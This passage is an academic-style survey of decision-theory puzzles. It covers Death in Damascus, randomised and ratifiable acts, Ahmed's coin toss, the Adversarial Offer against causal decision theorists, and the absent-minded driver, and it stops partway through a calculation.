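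Plommer finds the same mistake in some defences of CDT. His example is a game show in which one of two closed boxes holds $100, and opening box A earns a $10 bonus whatever is in it. The host puts the $100 in the box he foresees the contestant won't open. Deliberation settles on an 11/20 chance of opening A, where each box looks worth $55. Skyrms's model and Arntzenius both value this mixture of the two boxes at $55 as well, which would be right if the host foresaw only the odds. But if he foresees which box the contestant opens, the contestant never finds the $100, and the mixture is worth 11/20 of the bonus, or $5.50. A contestant committed to the mixture would rather open either box outright.

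Changing the odds doesn't help. Let M be a mixed act that picks A with probability p and B otherwise. If the predictor's record is equally good for acts that come from a chance device, then

U_M(M) = p · U_A(A) + (1 − p) · U_B(B)

U_M(A) = p · U_A(A) + (1 − p) · U_B(A)

The first line is smaller whenever B is unratifiable, because U_B(A) is then larger than U_B(B). Someone committed to M therefore prefers A outright, and by the same reasoning prefers B outright if A is unratifiable. In Damascus, an agent that is sure it will choose the even mixture values each city at 5, but the mixture itself is worth 0. Plommer thinks this is the right way to read the story, whose point is that nobody can cheat Death. If Death could not foresee the outcome of the agent's device, the agent would have an even chance of cheating him.

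A mixture can fail in this way without a predictor. In a case Plommer takes from the philosopher Andy Egan, Paul may press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul values a world without psychopaths at 10 and his own death at −100. He thinks he is 95% likely to be a psychopath if he presses and 5% likely if he doesn't. Deliberation leaves him with a 1/22 chance of pressing, and both acts then look worth 0. But if he does press, he is probably a psychopath, so the mixture is worth about −4.3. One might object that a die roll cannot be evidence about Paul's mental health. Plommer answers that pressing would then not be evidence of psychopathy, and the example requires that it is.

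Plommer still thinks that deliberation should end where it does in Skyrms's model, but for a reason he takes from Joyce. If an agent gives itself a 90% chance of staying in Damascus, staying looks worth 1 and leaving 9. If the agent also believes that it will do whatever looks best, it cannot consistently think that it will probably stay. Its beliefs are consistent only when both cities look equally good. This argument is about what the agent should believe, so it doesn't depend on what the mixture is worth.

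Plommer agrees with Joyce that going to either city is rational, but he rejects Joyce's claim that every mixture is rational too. No act of any kind is ratifiable here, so he concludes that rationality cannot require people to choose a ratifiable one. He admits that this leaves a practical difficulty, because an agent that notices itself packing for Aleppo will become more confident that it is going there and will want to unpack. It could resolve to go anyway, but it is unclear why it should stick to a plan that it now thinks is worse than the alternative.

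The resting point can also make an agent accept bad bets. Arbital describes a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives, and that the agent must buy or refuse at the same time as it picks a city. The CDT agent gives itself even odds of surviving, so it values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. If Death foresees which city the agent picks, the ticket never pays. This resembles Newcomb insurance, in which the CDT agent bets that a reliable forecast was wrong.

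### A coin that Death cannot predict

Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) gave the man in Damascus a third option. A merchant offers to toss a fair coin for a fee, d. If the man accepts, he must go to Aleppo if the coin lands heads and stay in Damascus if it lands tails. Death has foreseen whether the man will accept the offer, but he cannot foresee the toss. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018) sets out the case and Ahmed's proof, then disputes his conclusion.

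| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the toss | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

Wherever Death is, the coin is equally likely to land either way, so buying the toss is worth 5 − d. The causal expected utilities of the two cities, 10(1 − q) and 10q, always add up to 10. At least one of them is therefore 5 or more, whatever the agent believes about Death, so a CDT agent will never buy the toss, however small the fee.

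An EDT agent values each city at about 0, since it expects Death to be wherever it goes. The toss gives it an even chance of survival, so it buys at any fee below 5. If Death were right only 99% of the time, each city would be worth 0.1 and the agent would pay anything up to 4.9. That is almost half the value of its life, and a CDT agent would pay nothing for the same toss.

Buying isn't ratifiable either. If the agent is sure it will buy, and Death can do no better than pick a city at random, then going straight to either city is worth 5 and avoids the fee. Buying the toss is ratifiable only if it is free, because it is then Harper's mixed act.

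Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, proves that an agent with finitely many pure acts always has a ratifiable act, perhaps a mixed one, if randomising carries no penalty and is not in itself evidence of anything. The second condition fails if, for example, a predictor always puts the money in a red box when he foresees that someone will randomise. Randomising is then evidence that the money is in the red box, so that person would do better to take that box outright. The proof closely follows John Nash's proof that games have equilibria. It also assumes that, once the odds are fixed, the device's outcome is unrelated to what the predictor has done, so it does not apply to Plommer's game-show host.

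Halpern gives an example, from his work with the computer scientist Rafael Pass, in which the first condition fails. If players of rock-paper-scissors must pay a fee to randomise, however small, the game has no equilibrium. A player who randomises could do better by picking the best reply to the opponent's most likely move and saving the fee, and no pair of fixed moves is stable. Harper had called cases without a ratifiable act pathological. Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes mental effort and a fee for it seems perfectly normal to him. He thinks, much as Joyce does, that an agent should take the best act by CDT's standard and put up with any regret.

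### Which random events Death can foresee

An agent that wants a coin toss might not need to buy one. Lu suggests that it could flip a penny of its own, or let its indecision do the work, as Harper described. CDT would then be right to refuse the merchant, because the agent can get the same protection for nothing. Whether this works depends on what Death can predict. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *Dicing with death*, observes that something must break the tie if a CDT agent finishes its deliberation undecided. This tie-breaker will look like chance to the agent, but Death may be able to foresee it. He gives the average scores for each combination:

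| What Death can predict | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-breaker only (Ahmed's case) | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The CDT agent does better when Death can't predict its tie-breaker, and Schwarz counts these two cases as counterexamples to EDT. That conclusion seems premature, because the CDT agent's advantage comes from a free source of randomness that the EDT agent isn't using. Schwarz's EDT agent can only pick a city or buy the coin toss. If it could also remain undecided and let the tie-breaker act, it would value that option at 5 whenever Death couldn't foresee the result, and it would do as well as the CDT agent.

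The table also relies on an assumption that favours CDT, namely that it at least recommends indecision in Ahmed's case. Schwarz thinks that it doesn't. In Skyrms's model, the value of indecision is an average of the values of the two cities, so it would be worth 5. But an undecided agent whose tie-breaker Death has foreseen is certain to die, so its indecision is worth 0. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and buying the toss all look better. Once the agent is sure of one city, it prefers the other. If it is sure that it will buy the toss, it prefers to go straight to a city and save the fee. So no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Plommer reached much the same result for his game show. Lu finds a stable point at even odds between the cities, but only because Lu uses the average to value indecision.

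Schwarz doubts that this counts against CDT as heavily as Ahmed supposes. EDT recommends buying the coin even for a very high fee, so he imagines that the agent must give up both arms for it. An agent confident that it will do so should think that Death's location is independent of where the coin will send it. It could then go straight to Aleppo, with the same even chance of survival, and keep its arms. Schwarz suggests that buying seems obviously right to people because they assume that some option must be rational, and can see that going straight to either city is not.

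This argument gives the agent a reason to doubt its decision to buy, but no better option. If the agent acts on that doubt and sets off for Aleppo, Death will have foreseen the journey. Schwarz concedes something close to this. When no option is stable, he says, one might accept that decision theory gives no recommendation, or add a rule for ranking the unstable options. If the rule ranks each option by its value to an agent that is sure of choosing it, buying the toss comes first, because it is worth 5 − d and the others are worth 0.

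### Whether anyone could have Death's powers

Lu's main objection is that the story is incoherent. It doesn't explain how Death can foresee the way the agent will break a tie when the agent itself cannot, or why he can't then foresee the coin too. Lu considers two explanations. Death might fit statistical models to the agent's past behaviour, but few people meet Death often enough to provide the data, and anyone who had survived many meetings would have good reason to doubt his powers. Alternatively, Death might simulate the agent's reasoning. The simulation would reach the same tie, and Lu argues that even a perfect one could not predict how the tie breaks, because the last step looks random to the agent.

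Neither argument settles the matter. Death could learn from what other people did when they met him, even if this agent never has. An event can also look random to the agent without being random, as with Levinstein and Soares's pseudo-random coin or a computer program that breaks ties with a seeded random number generator. Death's powers as Ahmed describes them are therefore coherent for an agent that randomises in these ways, though the same program might also be able to consult a quantum device whose output nobody can foresee. Those powers are less plausible for a human being, whose final wavering may depend on chance events in the brain.

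Lu also tries to explain why buying the coin seems attractive, using two versions of a penalty kick. A goalkeeper saves 99% of the penalties he faces, and the kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of the shot but leave him with a small scar. In the first version, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements right up to the kick. CDT correctly recommends using the gadget, because it makes those movements useless to the goalkeeper. In the second version, the goalkeeper decides where to dive when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then give the kicker a scar and no benefit, and that people favour Ahmed's coin because they confuse his case with the first version.

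But if the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties with his eyes closed, and cannot foresee what the gadget will do, then kickers who use it will score about half the time and the others almost never. Someone who thinks the man in Damascus should buy the coin will probably think this kicker should use the gadget. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that, under CDT, a chance device is worth using only if it interferes with how the forecast is made, so it has no benefit once the forecast is complete.

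### Letting the forecast vary with the choice

Levinstein and Soares consider a version of Ahmed's case in which life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1. By CDT's standard, the coin is worth $499 and at least one city is worth $500 or more. They find it hard to believe that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin if they really faced this choice.

An FDT agent buys the coin because it treats Death's forecast as depending on what its decision procedure returns. If the procedure returned "Aleppo" or "Damascus", Death would be in that city. If it returned "buy the coin", Death would know that but could only guess at the toss, so the agent would have an even chance of survival. If there is no coin and fleeing costs $1, the FDT agent stays and dies without paying. A CDT agent at its resting point would pay the $1 to flee almost half the time, and would still die.

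EDT gives the same advice, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejects EDT because it also recommends acts that are signs of a good outcome but do nothing to cause it. Suppose a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter, which he does only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay him $1,000, or the house has termites and she will refuse. Given the letter, paying is excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, since its decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether the house has termites.

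FDT's advice depends on how Death makes his forecast, so Lu's question still matters for FDT. Levinstein and Soares say that any reliable method will do, even looking up an appointment book, because the book's contents depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Their own example of the predictor who relies on eye colour shows that reliability is not enough. If Death's book recorded habits that the agent's present reasoning does not help explain, an FDT agent would have no more reason than a CDT agent to pay for the coin.

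They also accept in a note that the coin refutes only some versions of CDT, including Joyce's and Arntzenius's, and that another version, such as one using Schwarz's ranking of unstable options, might recommend buying it. Their more general counterexample, Death on Olympus, has no coin. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk with the gods, a privilege worth $1,501.

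| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, each city has a higher payoff than climbing, so CDT rules out climbing. But Death will be wherever the agent goes, so going to either city yields 0, while climbing yields 500. EDT and FDT therefore both recommend climbing.

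### What the coin shows about CDT

Everyone in this debate accepts Ahmed's proof that an agent maximising causal expected utility will never pay for the coin, but they disagree about whether refusing is a mistake. In his case, people who refuse almost always die, and people who buy live half the time. Lu grants this, but compares the case to one in which a demon punishes anyone who reasons as CDT recommends, and says that a theory of rational choice is not at fault when its followers are put in bad circumstances.

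This defends two-boxing better than it defends refusing the coin. Two-boxers can say that they were choosing between $1,000 and nothing, whereas one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. In Damascus everyone has equally good options. One city is safe, the other is fatal, and the merchant sells a coin toss to anyone at the same price. A causal theorist can correctly point out that every victim would have survived in the other city without paying, but this is no use as advice, because an agent that picks a city can be almost certain it has picked the fatal one.

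Ahmed's example is therefore a stronger objection to CDT than Newcomb's problem, but only when Death can foresee how the agent breaks ties and cannot foresee the coin. An agent with its own source of randomness that Death cannot predict does not need the merchant, and any theory that lets it use that source will give it an even chance for free. Olympus shows that the underlying complaint about CDT, that it ignores how closely the forecast follows the choice, can be made without any randomness. The coin raises a separate problem for defenders of CDT who rely on mixed acts, because Harper's even mixture rescues CDT from Death in Damascus only if it is free and Death cannot foresee its outcome. A fee makes the mixture unratifiable, and the mixture does not help the agent if Death can foresee the outcome.

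## Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

The man in Damascus cannot avoid his appointment, so a causal theorist can blame his death on bad circumstances. That excuse is harder to make if the agent could have walked away at no cost. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe such a case, which they call the Adversarial Offer. A seller has two closed boxes, B1 and B2, and charges $1 for either. A buyer may take one box or neither, but not both. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. She is right 75% of the time, and both of them know this. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no randomising device that she cannot predict. His net gains are:

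| | Forecast: B1 | Forecast: B2 | Forecast: no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A buyer finds $3 in his box only if the seller was wrong about him, which happens a quarter of the time. She therefore makes an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25 on each sale, and he loses the same amount. He would do better to buy nothing, as EDT and the policy-level theories recommend.

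A CDT buyer uses the probabilities he has before taking his own choice into account. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted B1, B2 and no purchase. A box holds money unless she expected him to buy it, so

P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀. At least one box must therefore have a probability of 1/2 or more of holding $3, so CDT values buying it at 1/2 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 or more. Buying nothing is worth $0, so a CDT buyer will always buy a box, whatever he believes about the seller. He will regret it as soon as he has paid, because his choice is evidence that the box is empty, and he will then agree with the seller that the box is worth only 75 cents.

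CDT agents do badly in Newcomb's problem too, but they don't lose money there. A two-boxer expects only the $1,000, so it would never pay more than that to play. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that any theory does badly in a problem that rewards following a rival theory. They think a voluntary loss is more serious, partly because the seller profits from it, which gives anyone who can predict CDT agents a reason to make them this offer.

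### Paying to avoid the offer

EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate expectations, so an expected loss might not persuade a causal theorist. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a stage that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will accept, and he can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

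A CDT buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. He can't make that purchase yet, so he treats it as evidence about what the boxes contain. A box that he buys will be empty three times out of four, so he expects to lose $0.25 and pays $0.20 to cancel the sale. That is a certain loss, which he could have avoided by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss to whoever accepts them a Dutch book.

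Following EDT on Monday wouldn't save him if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. The seller would prefer him to refuse on Monday, since she expects to make 25 cents from the sale. She might have tried selling him a box and then charging a small fee to take it back, but a buyer who foresaw that he would return the box might not buy it.

One might object that the sale is not a proper Dutch book, because the bookmaker must not know more than the victim and the seller knows what she predicted. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a third person could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed.

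A causal theorist could also point out that CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem changes once the predictor has examined the agent, and that EDT's changes once the agent sees into transparent boxes. But an event explains each change. In the first case the agent loses its influence over the opaque box, and in the second it learns what the boxes contain. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's assessment changes only because the purchase is now his present choice instead of a future one.

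### How accurate the seller must be

The seller can profit with much less than 75% accuracy. A CDT buyer is certain to buy something, so she only has to predict which box, and she would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose that her accuracy is 1/2 + ε and that she puts x dollars in the box she expects him to leave. Her expected profit is

1 − (1/2 − ε)x

which is positive if x is less than 2/(1 − 2ε). The buyer is certain to find one of the boxes attractive if x/2 is more than the $1 price, so x must be above 2. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) will therefore work. With 75% accuracy, the upper limit is $4. With 51% accuracy it is about $2.04, so she could offer $2.02 and make an average of one cent per sale.

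Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that most people are predictable enough for this. They mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds online by October 2020 and had won 61% more often than it lost, or about 62% of the rounds that weren't draws. The program could study its opponents' earlier moves, whereas a seller may have only one purchase to predict. But she could also succeed with a smaller advantage.

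Neal argues that a CDT participant's wavering in Newcomb insurance already amounts to randomising, but leaves open whether this argument also shows that nobody could stage the Adversarial Offer. The buyer does have reason to waver, since leaning towards B1 makes B2 look better. But Newcomb insurance requires an accuracy above 75%, while the seller only needs to predict better than chance. Wavering would therefore protect the buyer only if it left no detectable bias towards either box.

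Neal's argument is weaker still if the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code. She can run the program and see which box it chooses, however many times it switches between them first. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that if following CDT required being unpredictable, no such program could follow CDT, and they find this unsatisfactory.

### Giving the buyer a coin

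Now suppose the buyer tosses a coin that the seller cannot predict, and buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. He then makes a profit on average, whatever she predicted. If she put money in only one box, he buys that box half the time and gains an average of 1/2 × 3 − 1 = $0.50. If she expected no purchase, both boxes contain money and he gains $2.

Orthodox CDT permits the buyer to toss the coin but never requires it, because by the averaging argument the toss is never worth more than the better box. He will consider tossing only if both boxes look equally good, and even then he could break the tie alphabetically and buy B1 every time, which would let the seller profit as before. The seller can also prevent the tie by always leaving an extra cent in B1, so a buyer who thinks the $3 is equally likely to be in either box will prefer B1.

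A CDT buyer who insists on ratifiable acts has to toss the coin. If he is sure he will buy B1, he expects the money to be in B2. If he is sure he will buy nothing, he expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. But if he is sure he will toss, he has no reason to favour either box. Each box is then worth $0.50, the same as the toss, so he has nothing to gain by changing his mind. This version of CDT can also handle the extra cent, because the buyer adjusts until the boxes look equally good again.

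The coin helps only if its result is independent of the forecast. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a seller who simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box the simulation doesn't buy, or in one at random if it buys neither. If the buyer and the simulation randomise separately, the best policy is to buy a box at random. If they share the same random numbers, they always buy the same box, so the real buyer's box is always empty and the best policy is to buy nothing. CDT still recommends buying, because whichever box the simulation is less likely to have bought has at least an even chance of holding the money.

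### When the seller punishes randomising

By tossing a coin, the buyer can make his choice of box unpredictable, but his decision to toss it may be as predictable as his choice would otherwise have been. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to design offers where a buyer gains nothing from having an unpredictable coin.

In the first design, the seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will choose at random. This is the rule from Nozick's note, applied to both boxes. A buyer who tosses a coin pays $1 for a box that is probably empty, so the seller profits from random purchases as well as deliberate ones.

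A CDT buyer's choice now depends on r, the probability he assigns to her having predicted a toss. His probabilities of finding money in the two boxes add up to 1 − r + p₀. If r is below 1/3, he must value at least one box at more than $1, so he buys. If r is above 2/3, he must give each box less than a 1/3 chance of holding money, so he declines. Between these values, his choice depends on his other beliefs. This design is therefore an unreliable way to exploit CDT, because a buyer who suspects that she predicted a toss may keep his money.

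The buyer's suspicion still doesn't give him a stable decision. If he is sure that he will decline, he should expect the seller to have foreseen this and filled both boxes, so he would rather buy. If he is sure that he will toss the coin, he should expect both boxes to be empty and would rather decline. If he is sure that he will buy a particular box, he prefers the other. Including declining among the randomised options doesn't help, because the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts that his choice will depend on the device. No act is ratifiable, so Harper's rule, which previously required the coin, no longer selects any act. Halpern's proof that a ratifiable act exists doesn't cover Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, because randomising is itself evidence about the boxes.

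This result depends on how the seller detects randomising. Suppose instead that she simulates the buyer twice, with separate random numbers, and leaves the boxes empty only if the simulations choose differently. If the buyer takes each box with probability a and otherwise declines, the chance that a given box holds money is

(1 − 2a)² + a²

This is 1/3 when a is about 0.24, and each box is then worth exactly its price. Buying each box 24% of the time and neither box the remaining 53% is therefore ratifiable, and the buyer breaks even. To leave him without a ratifiable act, the seller must respond to his randomising itself, not just to a disagreement between two simulations.

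In the second design, the seller watches the buyer choose. If she sees him toss a coin, she takes the money out of the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine a device that detects the brain activity of someone counting out "Eeny, meeny, miny, moe". If the buyer doesn't randomise, she leaves the boxes as she filled them based on her forecast.

Here tossing the coin causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT takes the penalty into account. Buying at random is worth about −$1, which is worse than declining, so a CDT buyer won't do it. He then faces the original offer, where at least one box looks worth $0.50 or more. He buys it and loses $0.25 on average. The design works even against CDT buyers who would normally toss a coin to break a tie. Again, no act is ratifiable.

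| | Orthodox CDT | CDT with ratifiability | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unpredictable coin | Buys and loses $0.25 | No ratifiable act | Declines |
| Unpredictable coin, no penalty | May toss, but need not | Tosses and gains $0.50 | Tosses and gains $0.50 |
| Penalty if the seller predicts a toss | Depends on beliefs | No ratifiable act | Declines |
| Penalty if the seller sees a toss | Buys and loses $0.25 | No ratifiable act | Declines |

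A causal theorist might say that nobody could tell whether a buyer is choosing at random in his head, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason why this should be harder than predicting his choice. They also suggest a design that doesn't require watching him. The seller leaves the boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but makes the possible prize large enough to overcome the buyer's suspicion. One of the boxes must have a probability of at least (1 − r)/2 of holding the prize, so if r is 0.8, a prize above $10 will tempt him. But she then profits only if the box he buys holds the prize less than one time in ten. She must therefore predict more accurately when the buyer is more suspicious, and she must know how suspicious he is.

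A defender of ratifiability could reply that the buyer should make it unpredictable whether he will randomise. Tossing a second coin to decide whether to toss the first wouldn't help, because his purchase would still depend on chance and the seller could foresee the whole arrangement. He would have to hide his way of choosing from her. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that anyone who assumes this is always possible might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems can arise.

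This reply seems too strong for human buyers. A seller might know from experience that people prefer the box on the left without knowing which of them carry a coin. The reply is better when the buyer is a program and the seller has its code, since the code shows both whether the program will consult a random source and what it will do if it doesn't.

### Remaining undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz replies to the version with the Monday payment by objecting that Oesterheld and Conitzer's CDT buyer relies on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an act must have the highest expected utility at the time the agent chooses it. Buying either box fails this test, and so does buying nothing, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer can expect a profit on Tuesday.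 He should then refuse to pay on Monday, and he will do better than an EDT buyer who declines both offers.

If the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, no option is stable, as in Ahmed's case. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, and if CDT can yield that verdict, the problem disappears. He could also understand someone who held that rationality gives no guidance in such a case. On that view, a buyer who expected to buy a box anyway should pay the $0.20, but Schwarz doesn't think both steps towards the loss would count as rational under CDT.

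CDT itself doesn't explain why buying nothing is better. One could add a rule that ranks unstable acts by their value to someone who is sure of choosing them. Buying nothing would then be worth $0 and either box −$0.25, so the buyer would decline. But EDT assigns these same values, so CDT would be avoiding the loss by using EDT's method whenever its own failed to settle on an act.

Schwarz discusses a second example, from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that this rule would not fix. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one and −$100 in the third. If the agent picks A and keeps it, the predictor probably foresaw this and put $100 in B, so swapping would have gained the agent $40. If the agent picks A and swaps it for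 B, the predictor probably put −$100 in A and $0 in B, so swapping has reduced the agent's loss from $100 to $60. CDT therefore recommends swapping in either case. Swapping is also ratifiable, so a rule for unstable acts does not apply.

Agents who swap lose $60 if the predictor is right, while those who keep their first box break even. Schwarz accepts CDT's advice and compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts less money in the boxes of people who will swap. An agent could avoid the loss by using an unpredictable coin to pick the first box. That box and the next one would then be worth the same on average, so CDT would recommend not swapping, which saves the $60.

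### Changing causal decision theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also consider whether the theory could avoid the loss and still recommend two-boxing. One suggestion is to choose whole policies, so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan CDT would have had him commit to on Monday. Opting out on Monday costs $0.20 and refusing both offers costs nothing, so he would never choose a plan that includes opting out.

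This prevents the sure loss but not the expected loss. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday CDT still expects a plan to buy one of the boxes to gain at least $0.50. The buyer therefore refuses to pay $0.20, then buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. The original offer involves only one decision, so choosing policies changes nothing there.

It is also unclear which decisions belong to the same policy. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent that decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor scans its brain on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent must follow the plan that CDT would have favoured before its first decision, it takes one box, because on Thursday it could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, its first decision comes after the scan, so it takes both boxes. In another example, the buyer's wife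 decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20. She shares his beliefs, decision theory and bank account, but it's hard to say whether the couple has one policy or two.

Another suggestion is to let the buyer use several probability distributions instead of one. In some of them B1 is probably empty, and in others B2 is. He judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Both boxes then look like bad purchases, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more under every distribution.

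This proposal works only if the buyer considers a wide enough range of distributions. A box that costs $1 and may contain $3 looks bad to him only if he thinks its chance of holding the money could be below 1/3. If he thinks the chance is between 40% and 60%, he expects to gain at least $0.20 from either box, so he buys one. The proposal also conflicts with a principle some philosophers defend, that a rational agent should always accept one of two complementary bets, such as the two boxes here. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite the philosopher Seamus Bradley, who rejects this principle for agents with imprecise probabilities.

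Unlike orthodox CDT, this version can give the buyer a positive reason to toss a coin. If he is sure that at least one box is full, buying at random is worth at least $0.50 under every distribution, while choosing either box outright has a bad worst case. If he thinks the seller may have foreseen the toss and left both boxes empty, tossing also has a bad worst case, and he declines.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests a different change in response to a similar problem, the Frustrater. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. The predictor puts $100 in one box if it expects the agent to take the other, or $50 in each if it expects the agent to take the envelope. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so orthodox CDT values at least one of them at $50 or more, which is above the value of the envelope. Solomon replaces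 ordinary expected utility with a theory from the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. An option's value is its worst outcome plus each successive improvement, with each improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. In Solomon's example, the function squares the probability. An agent who thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope, and a 25% chance for each box, then values each box at only $31.25 and takes the envelope.

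The same defence also handles Two Rooms, a case devised by the philosopher Jack Spencer that resembles the Monday payment. The agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. An orthodox CDT agent takes the $35 because it expects to choose badly in the second room, even though it could take the $40 envelope there. An agent that is risk-averse enough to take the envelope enters the second room. Solomon accepts that causal theorists who think this kind of risk aversion is irrational can't use this defence, and mentions a plan-based version of CDT as a possible alternative.

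In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer who squares probabilities values a box with an even chance of holding $3 at −1 + 3 × 1/4 = −$0.25, so he declines. But if the seller raises the prize above $4, he will think at least one box is worth buying, as long as he believes she fills at least one. With 75% accuracy she can't profit from a prize that large, because she would pay out more than $1 per sale on average. With 90% accuracy she can offer $5 and make an average of $0.50 per sale. The buyer's caution therefore raises the accuracy she needs from just over 50% to just over 75%, but a seller who predicts better than that can still profit from him.

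## Gains from randomising when nobody is predicting

In every case so far, a coin was useful because somebody had tried to forecast the agent's choice, but a coin can also be useful when nobody is forecasting anything. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0. If he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He can't leave himself a note.

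He can't plan to exit only at the second, because he won't know when he is there. One pure plan is to exit whenever he can, which yields 0, and the other is always to drive on, which yields 1. But he could also toss a coin at each exit. If q is his chance of driving on each time, he gets home with probability q(1 − q) and reaches the motel with probability q², so the plan is worth

V(q) = 4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

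The slope, 4 − 6q, is zero at q = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. The driver should therefore exit with probability 1/3. Even a fair coin gives him 1.25, which is better than either pure plan.

This doesn't contradict the averaging result, which assumes that the agent randomises only once, to pick a pure act, and then carries that act out. If the driver tossed his coin once, in the bar, and obeyed it at both exits, he would end up either in the dangerous area or at the motel, and his expected payoff would be at most 1. Tossing again at each exit breaks the assumption, because he can then drive past the first exit and turn off at the second, which neither pure plan allows. The usual worry about P(s) doesn't arise, since nothing about the road is uncertain.

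Piccione and Rubinstein call the driver's condition absentmindedness, meaning that he can face the same decision twice on one journey without being able to tell. They prove, following a 1957 result by John Isbell, that randomising can be strictly better only for an agent in this condition. For any other agent, including one who merely forgets a fact learned earlier, each probability enters the expected payoff only once, so it can always be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering that payoff.

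Pseudo-random numbers are enough for the driver, even if someone could easily predict them, as long as he gets a separate number at each exit. A generator that restarted from the same seed each time would give him the same number at both exits, which is no better than tossing the coin in the bar.

### Whether to keep to the plan

The example became famous because the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he reaches an exit. Suppose first that he has no coin and has decided always to drive on. This plan takes him past both exits, so when he comes to one, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off then looks worth 2, and driving on only 1. He now wants to turn off, even though he knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. But if he reasons that he would have turned off at the first exit too, he must conclude that this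 is the first exit and so he should drive on.

A coin doesn't remove the problem. With q at 2/3, he would meet the second exit two-thirds as often as the first over many journeys, so at any exit he gives a probability of 0.6 to its being the first. If he keeps that belief and reconsiders his odds for both exits, his expected payoff is

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q)

Keeping to the plan is worth 1.6, but changing q to 1/3 is worth 1.8. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9. At the bar, that plan is worth about 1.19, less than the original plan's 4/3.

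Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit decides only what to do there, and can't also decide for the exit where he isn't. He should therefore take his odds at the other exit as given. If he would turn off there one time in three, his options now are worth

exit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

drive on: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

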